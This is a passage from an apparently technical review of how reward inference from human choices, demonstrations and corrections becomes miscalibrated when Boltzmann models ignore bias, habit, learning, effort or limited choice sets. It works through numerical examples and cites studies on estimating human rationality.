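For an unbiased chooser with the same reward, coverage stays between about 90% and 95%. The bias pulls the estimate down by about 0.2 in every row, and coverage collapses because the interval becomes narrower than that error. Hong and colleagues' gridworld experiments are an extreme case because they used exact action probabilities instead of samples, which amounts to unlimited data. A posterior would have had no width, so with any error in the estimate, the true reward would have fallen outside it.

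Experiments can therefore show small reward errors even when coverage is very poor. Whether the error or the coverage matters more depends on how the machine uses the posterior. If it only chooses between two prizes, an error of 0.2 is harmless unless their values are close. If it uses the width of the posterior to decide when to stop asking, the bias also affects how much data it collects. To bring the standard deviation down to 0.1, an observer needs about 240 choices from the unbiased chooser. It needs only 100 from the person who halves the distant prize, and it then stops with an estimate that is wrong by 1.

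## What do inconsistency and habit do to the stated uncertainty?

People also depart from their reward in ways less regular than a bias. They make mistakes, disagree with each other, learn, get tired and repeat old choices without thinking. A Boltzmann model has only one parameter, β, to account for all of this.

Suppose an observer sees 100 choices between the nearby prize worth 1 and the distant prize worth θ, and 75 are for the distant prize. With β = 2 and a flat prior, the 95% credible interval for θ runs from about 1.3 to 1.8. The choices could come from one person who prefers the distant prize but slips a quarter of the time, independently on each occasion. They could come from 100 different people, 75 who would always take the distant prize and 25 who never would. They could also come from one person who took the nearby prize 25 times before trying the distant one and then never went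 back, or from one who decided only once a day and made that day's choice five times.

The posterior is the same in every case, because the likelihood depends only on how many choices of each kind there were, not on their order or on who made them. If β is 2, the posterior is right for the person who slips. For the 100 people, it describes a mild preference that none of them has. The person who learned probably values the distant prize at well over 1.8, since she took it 75 times in a row once she knew about it. The person who chose once a day made only 20 decisions, so her interval is too narrow.

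Boltzmann noise can account for slips if they are independent and more common when the options are close in value, and for some of the differences between people. It can't account for learning, fatigue or habit, which make each choice depend on what came before.

### Repeated choices counted as new evidence

Suppose a person's choices come in groups of m, and any two choices in the same group have a correlation of ρ. An observer who treats every choice as independent understates the variance of his estimate by a factor of

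1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If 100 choices consist of 10 decisions, each repeated 10 times, then m is 10, ρ is 1 and the factor is 10. The reported standard deviation is too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and a nominal 95% interval covers the true value only about 46% of the time. Much weaker correlations also reduce coverage. The table assumes an estimate that is unbiased and roughly normally distributed.

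| Choices per group | Correlation within groups | Standard deviation too small by a factor of | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 69% |
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 46% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 28% |

With a bias, more data drives coverage towards zero, but with this error the effect depends on which data the observer adds. If he collects 1,000 decisions instead of 10, each still repeated 10 times, coverage stays at about 46%, because the interval and the actual error shrink by the same proportion. If he collects more choices from the same few people, the groups get larger and coverage falls, as in the last row.

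Brown and Niekum deleted repeated state-action pairs from their demonstrations, which in effect assumes that ρ is 1 for repeats. Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution handles habit more gradually, since it assumes that a person picks a whole policy and sticks to it.

### People who differ in reliability

Even if everyone has the same reward, a single β may not fit them all. Suppose half of a group has β = 0.5 and the other half has β = 4. If one prize is worth 1 more than another, the group chooses it 80% of the time, as someone with β = 1.4 would. If it is worth 3 more, the group chooses it only 91% of the time, because the half with β = 0.5 still often chooses the less valuable prize. An observer who assumes β = 1.4 in both cases will conclude that the second difference is about 1.6 instead of 3.

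A common remedy is to give each rater a separate β. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that each person's β is still the same in every context. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, instead let β depend on recorded facts about the rater, such as age, and estimate it together with the reward. The reward intervals widen, as they should, because they now include uncertainty about β.

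In simulations with 200, 400 and 600 comparisons, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value between 94.8% and 95.8% of the time. The simulated raters followed the model exactly, so this mainly tests the computation. The method also treats all comparisons as independent, although a real rater usually answers many. If some people are careless in a way that their recorded details don't predict, each person's answers will be correlated and the intervals will be too narrow again.

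### When β is too low

Human data can also make a method underconfident. Suppose a prize is worth 10 to a person whose β is 2, and she chooses between it and each of 200 sums of money, evenly spaced from 0 to 20. The most likely value of the prize depends only on how many of the sums she turns down, so a wrong β doesn't move the estimate, though it does change the width of the interval.

| Assumed β | 95% interval | Actual coverage |
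|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | estimate ± 0.88 | over 99.9% |
| 2 (correct) | estimate ± 0.44 | 95% |
| 8 | estimate ± 0.22 | 67% |

An observer who sets β for careless people will therefore be underconfident about careful ones and ask them more questions than he needs to. This is usually a less serious mistake than acting on a wrong reward. But a low β can still do harm, since in the two-prize case it also changes the estimate.

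*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) gives a general reason to err toward a low β. At β = 0 the posterior is the same as the prior. As β grows without limit, the posterior rules out every reward under which the person's choice was not the best available, so a single mistake eliminates the true reward. In the paper's simulated gridworlds, overestimating β raised regret much more than underestimating it did.

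Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The researchers made the controls slippery so that the demonstrations would be hard to give. To infer each reward, they used a β fitted to the same person's data for the other four. This gave lower regret than the usual default of β = 1 for demonstrations, but made little difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. The default was presumably too high for the demonstrations and may well have been too low for the comparisons, so a method that uses one fixed β for both could be overconfident about rewards inferred from demonstrations and underconfident about those inferred from comparisons. The researchers judged the inferred rewards mainly by regret, which can't confirm this.

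Fitting β can also partly make up for a bias. It reduced regret when the simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic about chance events. Even where it helped, regret often stayed well above its level under a correct model of the bias.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Someone who is still learning what she likes makes mistakes that reinforce themselves. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied this with simulated people choosing between four slot machines. Each machine pays out with a fixed probability, which the person can learn only by playing. An observer sees which machines she plays but not the payouts, and has to infer the four probabilities.

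Suppose a demonstrator choosing among four machines stays with a machine after a win and switches at random after a loss. If she plays the same machine five times in a row, the first four plays must have paid out. If all payout probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the chance that this machine is the best of the four is 62.5%. But an observer might think that she already knows which machine is best and plays it 90% of the time, picking at random otherwise. He would then put the chance that another machine is better at about 1 in 23 million.

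Chan and colleagues computed posteriors from five plays by each of five kinds of learner, and scored each posterior by the logarithm of the density it gave to the true probabilities. Higher scores are better, and the prior scores 0.

| How the person learns | Observer knows how she learns | Observer assumes she already knows the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the machine with the best record, with 10% random plays | 0.49 | −0.23 |
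| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Plays each machine as often as she thinks it likely to be the best | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Favours machines that might turn out to be good, with some noise | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Balances trying and earning almost perfectly | 0.94 | 0.20 |

For three of the five learners, the observer who ignored learning ended up with beliefs less accurate than his prior, which again means he was overconfident. A robot that chose machines on the person's behalf, and was trained to expect someone who already knew the machines, did worse than the person would have done alone for four of the five learners.

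Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found much the same in a gridworld with 25 possible rewards. Their simulated demonstrator had to learn by trial and error which moves were rewarded. After 181 demonstrations, an observer that assumed the demonstrator's policy never changed assigned the true reward an average probability only slightly above the initial 4%. The average alone doesn't show whether the posterior stayed spread out or concentrated on wrong rewards. The latter seems more likely, because the observer treated the 181 demonstrations as independent evidence and multiplied their likelihoods.

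An observer who knows that a person is learning can sometimes infer more from her than from an expert. In one of Giles and Chan's examples, a person picks one of two actions, and a coin toss decides whether she gets an apple or a banana. An expert knows that her choice makes no difference, so the observer learns nothing from it. A learner who gets an apple and then tends to repeat the action probably likes apples. The observer doesn't need to know exactly how she learns. In the gridworld, he still gave the true reward a probability of 20% or more in many cases when his assumed learning rule was moderately wrong.

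Both papers used only simulated demonstrators, and Giles and Chan leave tests with real people to future work. Their results support the common practice of letting participants rehearse before recording, because the observer that ignored learning did worst on the earliest demonstrations.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

Most datasets of human feedback can't be used to answer this question because the same rater seldom judges the same output more than once, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. A few recent studies did ask people to repeat their judgments.

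In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot answers to each of their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated some of the comparisons and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated their choice in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one answer much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The 95% interval for the overall rate would be about 57% to 79% if the 75 comparisons were independent, but it should be wider because they came from only ten people.

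If a person picks one option with probability p each time, two independent answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 68% means that p is 0.8 and β times the reward difference is about 1.4. Both values are slightly too low if some people answered "about the same" the second time. But the same 68% would result if people had firm views on 36% of the comparisons and tossed a coin for the rest. A fixed β would fit the average in both cases, but in the second it would be too low for the firm views and too high for the coin tosses.

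Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated their questions far more often, asking people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. In the larger study, with 52 people, each session included three easy choices and three hard ones, each presented twice. On average, people gave their own more common answer over 99% of the time in the easy cases and 86% to 88% of the time in the hard ones. A Boltzmann model with a fixed β predicts this pattern, because it assumes people slip more often when the options are close in value.

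The differences between people are harder to explain this way. In the hard case that divided participants most evenly, the standard deviation of individual consistency was 14 percentage points. If everyone had the same 86% chance of giving their usual answer, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 8 points over 20 repetitions, or 11 over 10. People also disagreed about which patient to choose. The published averages imply a correlation of roughly 0.6 between two answers by the same person to this question. An observer who treated 20 answers from each person as independent evidence about one shared reward would state a standard deviation about 3.5 times too small, and their 95% interval would contain the true value only about 42% of the time.

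A larger study of the same kind, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), gives evidence of change over time. It analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the two models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

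Stronger evidence comes from the 153 people whose answers and fitted models both varied the most. In three of four tests, a model trained on one session predicted their later answers less accurately as more questions went by. Independent slips would have kept the error rate constant, so the way these people chose must have changed.

Other participants came to rely more heavily on the one feature they cared about most. Keswani and colleagues can't say whether these participants were getting tired or settling on a considered view. An analyst should discount the later answers if the cause was fatigue and the earlier ones if it was reflection, but a fixed β gives both the same weight. Reflection is plausible, because in interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some people changed their minds, while explaining their reasons, about whether a patient's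 dependants should matter. A rater in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) also seems to have learned. The rater rescored some of the images after six months, agreed moderately with the original scores (a weighted kappa of 0.54), and had become more critical of errors.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some answers don't reflect any preference. One rater in their data scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They accept that a noise model can reasonably treat a person who picks A in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference for A, but they object to using it when the answers depend on the wording of the question. In a set of harm ratings by 100 people, 16.7% of the paired scores for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale.

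They also found that the less consistent half of these raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and concluded that inconsistency is not symmetric noise. The scale may explain part of this link, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

However, repeating questions will not reveal a habit or a bias, because a person who always makes the same mistake gives consistent answers. An analyst who sets β from how often people repeat their answers will give that person a very high β and become even more confident in the wrong reward. The same happens if the person remembers their earlier answers, which is why both kidney studies shuffled the patients and their features between repetitions.

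### Personal, contextual and dynamic models

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that researchers need models of people that are personal, contextual and dynamic. Personality and knowledge affect the feedback a person gives. For example, an expert may give near-optimal demonstrations, while a novice may only be able to judge someone else's. Context matters because a doctor checking medical advice is likely to be more careful than someone using a phone assistant. People also change during an interaction as they learn about the system or lose energy and motivation. Lindner and El-Assady therefore want uncertainty estimates that are calibrated for how users might change, which none of the coverage tests on simulated demonstrators have checked.

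Lindner and El-Assady's position paper includes no experiment, but the later kidney studies support the personal and dynamic parts of its argument. The difference Ghosal and colleagues found between demonstrations and comparisons gives some support to the contextual part. Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge that researchers use simple models mainly to keep learning tractable, and that more realistic models will probably make it harder.

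Choices reveal only the product of β and the reward difference. An observer who lets β take any value in each context therefore can't tell whether someone who chooses erratically at work is careless there or has little preference between the outcomes. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing part of their formula for β in advance. Horter and colleagues lower β for answers that a cognitive bias is likely to have distorted, so that those answers count for less. This helps only if enough of the remaining answers are free of the bias and the observer can tell beforehand which ones they are.

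## What happens when the effort of acting or answering is left out?

Steering a robot with a keyboard takes effort, and so does watching clips closely enough to compare them. People weigh that effort against what they gain from it, whereas a simulated demonstrator usually faces only the penalties in the task's reward function. An observer who ignores effort will therefore tend to underestimate how much a person values things that are hard for her to get.

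An effort cost is the amount of reward a person would give up to avoid the work of acting or answering. Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013) list calories, muscle activity, force and fatigue as possible measures of physical effort in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*. According to *Cognitive control as a multivariate optimization problem* (2021), the effort cost rises roughly with the square of muscle force, whereas the body's energy use should rise only in proportion to it. Most people also dislike and avoid mental effort, as *The Cost of Regulating Effort* reports. Mental effort includes planning and paying attention. Time is a cost too, because a person could spend it on something else.

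If action a brings reward r(a) and costs effort c(a), a Boltzmann-rational person chooses it with probability proportional to

exp(β(r(a) − c(a))).

An observer who ignores effort uses exp(βr(a)) instead.

### Four extra key presses

Suppose a person can leave her usual route to collect a prize worth 1 to her. The detour takes 4 extra key presses, and the effort of each press subtracts 0.15, so she gains 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If her β is 5, she makes the detour 88% of the time. An observer who knows her β but ignores effort infers that the prize is worth 0.4. After 100 choices, his 95% credible interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.5.

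He predicts her choices correctly, including some he has never seen her make. Suppose a second prize, which he knows is worth 0.7 to her, lies on her usual route, and she can have only one. He expects her to take the second prize 82% of the time, and she does, because she still needs four key presses to get the first.

Now a robot fetches the prize for her, and pressing keys takes the robot no effort. The robot acts on the observer's posterior and brings the prize worth 0.7 instead of the one worth 1, so she loses 0.3 every time. Yet the 95% bound on regret is zero, because the posterior gives a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the better prize is worth more than 0.7. The observer's reward calibration is very poor even though its predictive calibration is excellent.

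The trip is worth 0.4 to this person as long as she presses the keys, so she makes no systematic mistake, unlike the impatient person who counted a delayed prize at half its worth. The observer makes the error by treating 0.4 as the value of the prize and passing it to a machine that needs a different amount of effort to make the trip.

### Telling effort from reward

The error becomes visible if the length of the detour changes.

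| Extra key presses | How often she makes the detour | Observer's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 88% |
| 2 | 97% | 88% |
| 4 | 88% | 88% |
| 6 | 62% | 88% |
| 8 | 27% | 88% |

With a prize worth θ and an effort penalty of c per key press, the log-odds of taking a detour of k presses are β(θ − kc). If k never changes, the choices determine only θ − kc. An observer who treats c as unknown gets a suitably wide interval for θ. For example, if he thinks c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.3, his 95% interval for θ is about 0.4 to 1.6 even after unlimited choices at k = 4.

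He can do better by varying the effort while keeping the prize the same. With 50 choices at 4 presses and 50 at 8, his 95% interval for θ would typically run from about 0.6 to 1.4. This is three times as wide as the interval of the observer who ignored effort, but it contains the true value. If he doesn't know β either, he can learn only that the prize is worth about 6.7 key presses to her. To set the scale, he needs choices involving something of known value, such as money.

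The two-length design also assumes that every key press adds the same effort penalty. If the penalty grew with the square of the number of presses, and was still 0.6 for four presses, the same calculation would give a prize of 2.2 instead of 1. Testing more than two lengths would show whether the penalty rises in a straight line with the number of presses.

Psychologists run experiments of this kind on people. Bustamante, Barch and colleagues (2024), in *Major depression symptom severity associations with willingness to exert effort*, had 52 people with major depression and 27 without it pick apples in virtual orchards for real money. Each tree gave fewer apples with every harvest, and travelling to a new one took effort. In some blocks, travel required rapid key presses with the little finger, either half or all of the number the person could manage. In others, it required an easy or a hard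 memory task. Rewards and travel times stayed the same, so if someone stayed longer at a dwindling tree when travel was harder, the researchers could attribute the difference to effort.

On average, participants avoided effort, but for a minority the inferred aversion was negative, meaning that they sought effort out. An observer who assumes that effort is always unpleasant would therefore be wrong about some people. The correlation between a person's aversion to mental effort and to physical effort was about 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.35. Measuring how much someone dislikes key presses may thus reveal little about how much she dislikes concentrating. The design measures only how much more participants disliked the harder condition than the easier one, not how much they disliked travelling overall.

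A second approach is to use a separate task to measure how much people mind effort. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information*, 26 adults decided how hard they would squeeze a handle to obtain information of no practical use. They also chose between money and squeezing, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how much each person minded the effort. This works only if the estimate also holds in the information task, so the researchers matched the two tasks closely.

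### Effort inferred from movement

Inverse optimal control is reward inference for continuous movement. The researcher assumes that a person moves as well as possible given her costs, her senses and her beliefs, and infers all three from her movement. In *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (2022), Straub and Rothkopf applied this approach to three people who had used a mouse to follow a blurred target that wandered randomly across a screen. The target came in six widths, some easier to see than others.

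The simplest model attributed every tracking error to poor vision. The fullest model let people trade accuracy against effort, by assuming that they minimise the sum over time of

(distance from the target)² + c × (size of the movement)².

It also allowed for unsteady hands and mistaken beliefs about how the target moved. A conventional vision test with the same people and targets had separately measured their visual uncertainty. For the five easier targets, the simplest model's estimates of this uncertainty were on average 3.46 times the test's, and the fullest model's were 2.39 times the test's. The fullest model also predicted the tracking data far better. The inferred effort cost differed between the three people.

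These results are good evidence that movement costs affect behaviour even in a task designed to measure vision. They also show how far simulated and human results can differ. In simulations with two minutes of tracking, the 95% credible interval for visual uncertainty ran from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value on average. In people, the estimate was 2.39 times the value from the conventional test, a much larger error than those intervals would suggest if the conventional test is accurate. Straub and Rothkopf point out that conventional vision tests also give different results from each other, so the test may account for part of the gap. For the hardest target the ratio rose to 4.40, a discrepancy that did not appear in simulated data. One possible explanation they give is that people stopped following a target they could still see, which would mean the effort cost was not constant. The study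 did not measure effort independently, so it could not check the inferred costs.

Berniker and colleagues tested whether an effort cost inferred in one setting predicts behaviour in another. Eight people pushed or pulled a fixed handle to steer a cursor towards a target, and earned points for landing close to it. The researchers fitted a cost function to each person's behaviour in a simple version of the task, then used it to predict how that person would behave when a virtual cliff pulled the cursor down, with or without random disturbances. The scoring stayed the same throughout.

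The predicted and actual cursor paths had average correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in the three new settings. But Berniker and colleagues also compared four features of the movement, such as peak force, for each of the eight people, and 25 to 29 of the 32 comparisons in each setting showed a significant difference. With small disturbances, for example, people's average peak upward force was 26 newtons, while the models predicted 17. Even in the simple setting used for fitting, 19 of the 32 comparisons differed significantly, so the assumed form of the cost function was probably wrong. The researchers could neither confirm nor rule out that people have one stable sense of effort.

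The effects of a person's beliefs can also be mistaken for those of effort. Someone who throws a bean bag short may be saving energy or may think the target is closer than it is. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) shows in simulations that the two can be separated by making the target harder to see in half of the trials, which increases the influence of prior beliefs but leaves the effort cost unchanged. With 45 trials at each of two levels of visibility, the posteriors for belief and effort were narrower and less correlated than with 90 trials at one level. In human data from one person trying to produce a given force, the best model included an effort cost, but different assumed costs led to very different conclusions about what that person expected.

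Actions that gather information can likewise look like a preference. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent that walked towards a light to see its own position before heading for its goal. A standard method inferred that the agent liked being near the light. Their method, which modelled what the agent could see, correctly attributed the detour to poor visibility.

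### Actions a person cannot perform

An action that a person can't perform is like one that takes infinite effort c. Its term exp(β(r − c)) falls to zero, so it should drop out of the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. The actions that remain are her choice set. If the observer leaves impossible actions in the sum, he will think she chose not to take them.

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a person using a joystick to make a robot arm carry coffee. She wants to keep the cup upright, but the controls are so awkward that she always spills at least three quarters of it. Suppose the robot considers only two possible rewards, one point for a full cup or one point for an empty one, with proportional credit for partial spills. It starts with equal probabilities and assumes β = 5. If it assumes she could have spilled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, three demonstrations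 that each spill 75% give odds of about 1,800 to 1 that she wants the coffee spilled. If it correctly assumes that only 75% and 100% were possible, the same demonstrations give odds of about 43 to 1 that she wants the cup kept full.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan compared several kinds of error about the choice set in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020). Their simulated people crossed gridworlds containing lava and always gave the best demonstration available to them. The table shows average regret relative to a robot that knew the correct choice set, with 24 cases per row. A negative value means the wrong choice set happened to help. The "best demonstration" is the best one across the person's set and the robot's.

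| Robot's assumed choice set | Could the person give the best demonstration? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Some options missing, some impossible | Yes | 0.00 |
| Some options missing, some impossible | No | 2.06 |

The last row is much worse because the person's best demonstration can be the worst one in the robot's assumed set, in which case the robot infers the opposite of what she wants.

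Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, while Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a small one. The table gives some support to assuming a small set when people have serious physical limits. A set that was too small did little harm on average, while one that was too large did more harm when the person couldn't give the best demonstration. But with only 24 cases per row, only the last row stands out clearly, and a few extreme cases account for much of its average.

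The papers also disagree about how the choice set affects a robot's confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that a robot with too large a choice set is at least as confident as one that knows the correct set, and a robot with too small a set is at most as confident. In the worst case, the robot with too large a set becomes certain of a wrong reward, while the one with too small a set keeps its prior. Freedman and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their simulations when the best demonstration was available to both sides.

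The proof assumes that people never make mistakes, which may explain part of the disagreement. If people sometimes make mistakes (a finite β), adding an option can make a robot less confident. Suppose β is 1 and two rewards start out equally likely. The person's demonstration scores 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second, and the only alternative scores 0 and 1 respectively. The robot gives the first reward a probability of 0.73. If it wrongly assumes the person also had a third option, scoring 0.9 under the first reward and −5 under the second, the probability falls to 0.62, because a person with the first reward would often have chosen that option instead.

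Both papers compare the robot's confidence with that of a robot given the correct choice set, so neither measures calibration directly. A less confident posterior can still be badly wrong. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, a person considers only routes that end at the goal, but the robot's inference doesn't account for this. Its posterior is less confident than it should be, yet the robot still acts on a poor estimate and has a regret of 0.67.

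Jonnavittula and Losey also tested their approach on ten students, who used a joystick with two directions of movement to control a robot arm with seven joints. In one task, they had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, but could not rotate the arm to get around it. In another, they stacked an object while the researchers added random movements. In the third, they carried coffee using controls that tilted the cup whenever the arm moved across the table. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task.

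The robot compared these demonstrations only with similar or simpler movements, such as noisier versions or ones that needed fewer joystick inputs. It estimated the reward more accurately and had lower regret than a standard method that assumed people could demonstrate anything. Students also rated it higher. Jonnavittula and Losey knew the true rewards and had a posterior for each student and task, but they used only the posterior's average to measure error. With 30 posteriors per method, they could have made a rough estimate of coverage.

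Physical interfaces can also add information a person didn't intend to give. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), people corrected a robot arm by pushing it, and a push meant to lower the arm might also move it sideways. If the robot treats both changes as deliberate, it learns something false, which the person then has to undo. In simulations with noisy users, learning only one aspect of the task from each push avoided these unintended changes.

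### The effort of answering

Comparisons remove most of these physical limits because a rater only has to press a button, but she still has to watch, remember and think. Effort can affect her answers in several ways, and each changes the likelihood differently. The human comparison experiments described earlier did not vary the effort of answering while keeping the clips the same, so they cannot show how large these effects are.

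A rater may call two clips equal because finding the better one isn't worth the trouble. A simple model says that she picks a winner only if the difference seems large enough. If clip A is worth d more than clip B, and τ is the threshold, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(d − τ))),

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(d + τ))),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. A more tired rater has a higher τ. With β = 2, d = 1 and τ = 0.8, she picks A 60% of the time, B 3% of the time and a tie 37% of the time. An observer who counts each tie as half a vote for each clip will estimate d at 0.65. If she skips those questions instead and the observer discards them, he will estimate d at 1.56. More answers would narrow the interval around the wrong value in either case. Discarding skipped questions is safe only if the decision to skip doesn't depend on which clip she would have preferred.

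Hurried answers compress large differences. If a rater answers at random with probability ε, then

P(A) = (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−βd)) + ε/2.

If the true ε is 30% and β is 2, an observer who assumes that ε is 10%, as Christiano and colleagues did, will estimate a difference of 1 as about 0.7 and a difference of 3 as about 1.0. The estimates are in the right order, but a machine comparing one large benefit with several small ones could still choose badly. If people hurry more over long or complicated clips, ε also varies from question to question, and no single assumed value will correct the error. A quick answer may still be careful, because a person can judge short clips in a few seconds.

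A rater can also save effort by judging only what is easy to see. Suppose she cares equally about a robot's speed, which is obvious, and about avoiding strain on its motors, which she would notice only if she watched the joints closely. Her true weights are 1 for speed and −1 for strain, but she judges by speed alone. The correct likelihood would treat her answers as depending only on speed, even though her reward also includes strain. An observer who assumes that she considered both will conclude that strain hardly matters to her. If speed and strain vary independently between clips and β is 2, the observer's 95% interval for the weight on strain after 100 comparisons would typically run from about −0.3 to 0.3.

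Freedman and colleagues describe a similar case in which a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The example is hypothetical, and they tested their theory only on simulated demonstrators.

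## Can better human models or better simulated people close the gap?

All the errors described so far come from wrong assumptions about the person, so an obvious fix is to learn more about her. Some researchers give the observer a better model of people, usually by estimating part of it from data. Others keep the method the same and build simulated people with more realistic faults.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

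A result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) limits the first approach. They model a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour from it.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give a one-line proof using a planner that ignores its reward and always does what the person did. More data can't rule this planner out. In a less contrived example, someone who minimises the negative of the true reward acts just like someone who maximises the true reward. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help much either, since "minimise" is no harder to describe than "maximise".

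The impatient person from earlier takes each of two prizes half the time. Perhaps the distant prize is worth 2 and she halves it because of the delay, or it is worth 1 and she has no bias. If an observer starts by giving each explanation a probability of 50%, he will stay at 50% however many choices he sees. He is well calibrated if half of the people who choose this way are impatient, but he can't learn from their choices whether that is so. Any fix therefore needs an assumption that doesn't come from the choices.

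### Estimating β along with the reward

The simplest repair is to stop treating β as known. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) estimates β together with the reward, and uses a low estimate as a warning that none of the robot's candidate rewards fits.

Their robot arm carries a cup and judges each path by three features: how fast the arm moves, how far the cup is from the table, and how close it comes to a laptop. A candidate reward is a list of three weights, θ. To fix the scale, the researchers make the squares of the weights sum to 1. The robot starts with equal probabilities over a grid of values for θ and β. After seeing a demonstration x, it multiplies the probability of each pair of values by

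exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x′)),

and rescales the results to sum to 1. Φ(x) lists the path's three features, which count as costs (hence the minus sign), and the sum runs over 1,500 alternative paths computed beforehand. If no choice of weights makes the demonstration look better than the alternatives, the values of β near 0 fit best. The posterior over θ then stays close to the prior, and the robot can ask for help or ignore the demonstration.

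The researchers told twelve people what to care about, then had them guide the arm from a shelf to a table. When the aim was to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations, each used alone, led the robot to the right weights with a high β. Pooling all 12 gave the same weights but a much lower β, because two people had guided the arm too close to the laptop. When the aim was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, which was not among the robot's features, the posterior stayed spread out and β was low, as intended.

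The method failed when people started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the body now also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence from one of these paths that the person cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this as a clear limitation. A low β reveals a wrong model only if the model fits badly, but the most misleading errors in the earlier examples came from models that fitted well.

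In the two-prize case, with β fixed at 2, 100 evenly split choices from the impatient person gave an interval for θ of 0.8 to 1.2. If the observer instead thinks that β could be anything from 0 to 5 and θ anything from −2 to 4, his 95% interval is about −1.3 to 3.3, which contains the true value of 2. But the prior alone would give −1.85 to 3.85, so he has learned almost nothing from her choices. If he then watches her choose between immediate prizes whose values he knows, he will find that her β is 2, and this better knowledge of β will shrink his interval back to 0.8 to 1.2, which excludes the true value.

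Bobu and colleagues also used the idea for corrections, in which a person pushes the robot while it moves. Their quick estimate of β compares the push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest equivalent push, k is the number of directions in which she can push, and λ is the weight on her effort. Twisting the cup upright also moves it slightly towards the table, but very inefficiently, so a robot whose only feature is height computes a low β and barely changes its weights. In a study with 12 more people, this method significantly reduced regret when they corrected something outside the robot's features, and made no significant difference otherwise.

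The repair assumes that an efficient push is deliberate and that an inefficient one reflects something the robot doesn't know about, but a clumsy person would also get a low β. The researchers learned typical β values from the pushes of people they had told what to correct, so even this method depends on assigned rewards.

### Fitting β where the reward is known

Ghosal and colleagues use assigned rewards more directly by fitting β to a person's behaviour under known rewards. They fit β separately for demonstrations, for comparisons and, in simulation, for emergency stops, where the person decides when to halt the robot.

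The value of β also affects which question the robot should ask. A demonstration from a very reliable person is more informative than a comparison, because she picks one path out of many. But an unreliable person's demonstration often reveals little about her reward, so the robot learns more by asking her to compare two paths that differ in a useful way. In one simulated test, demonstrations had a β of 0.1 and comparisons a β of 10. A robot that assumed a β of 1 for both lost more by asking the wrong questions than by misreading the answers. In the study with seven people, fitting β helped most when the robot could choose between the two kinds of question.

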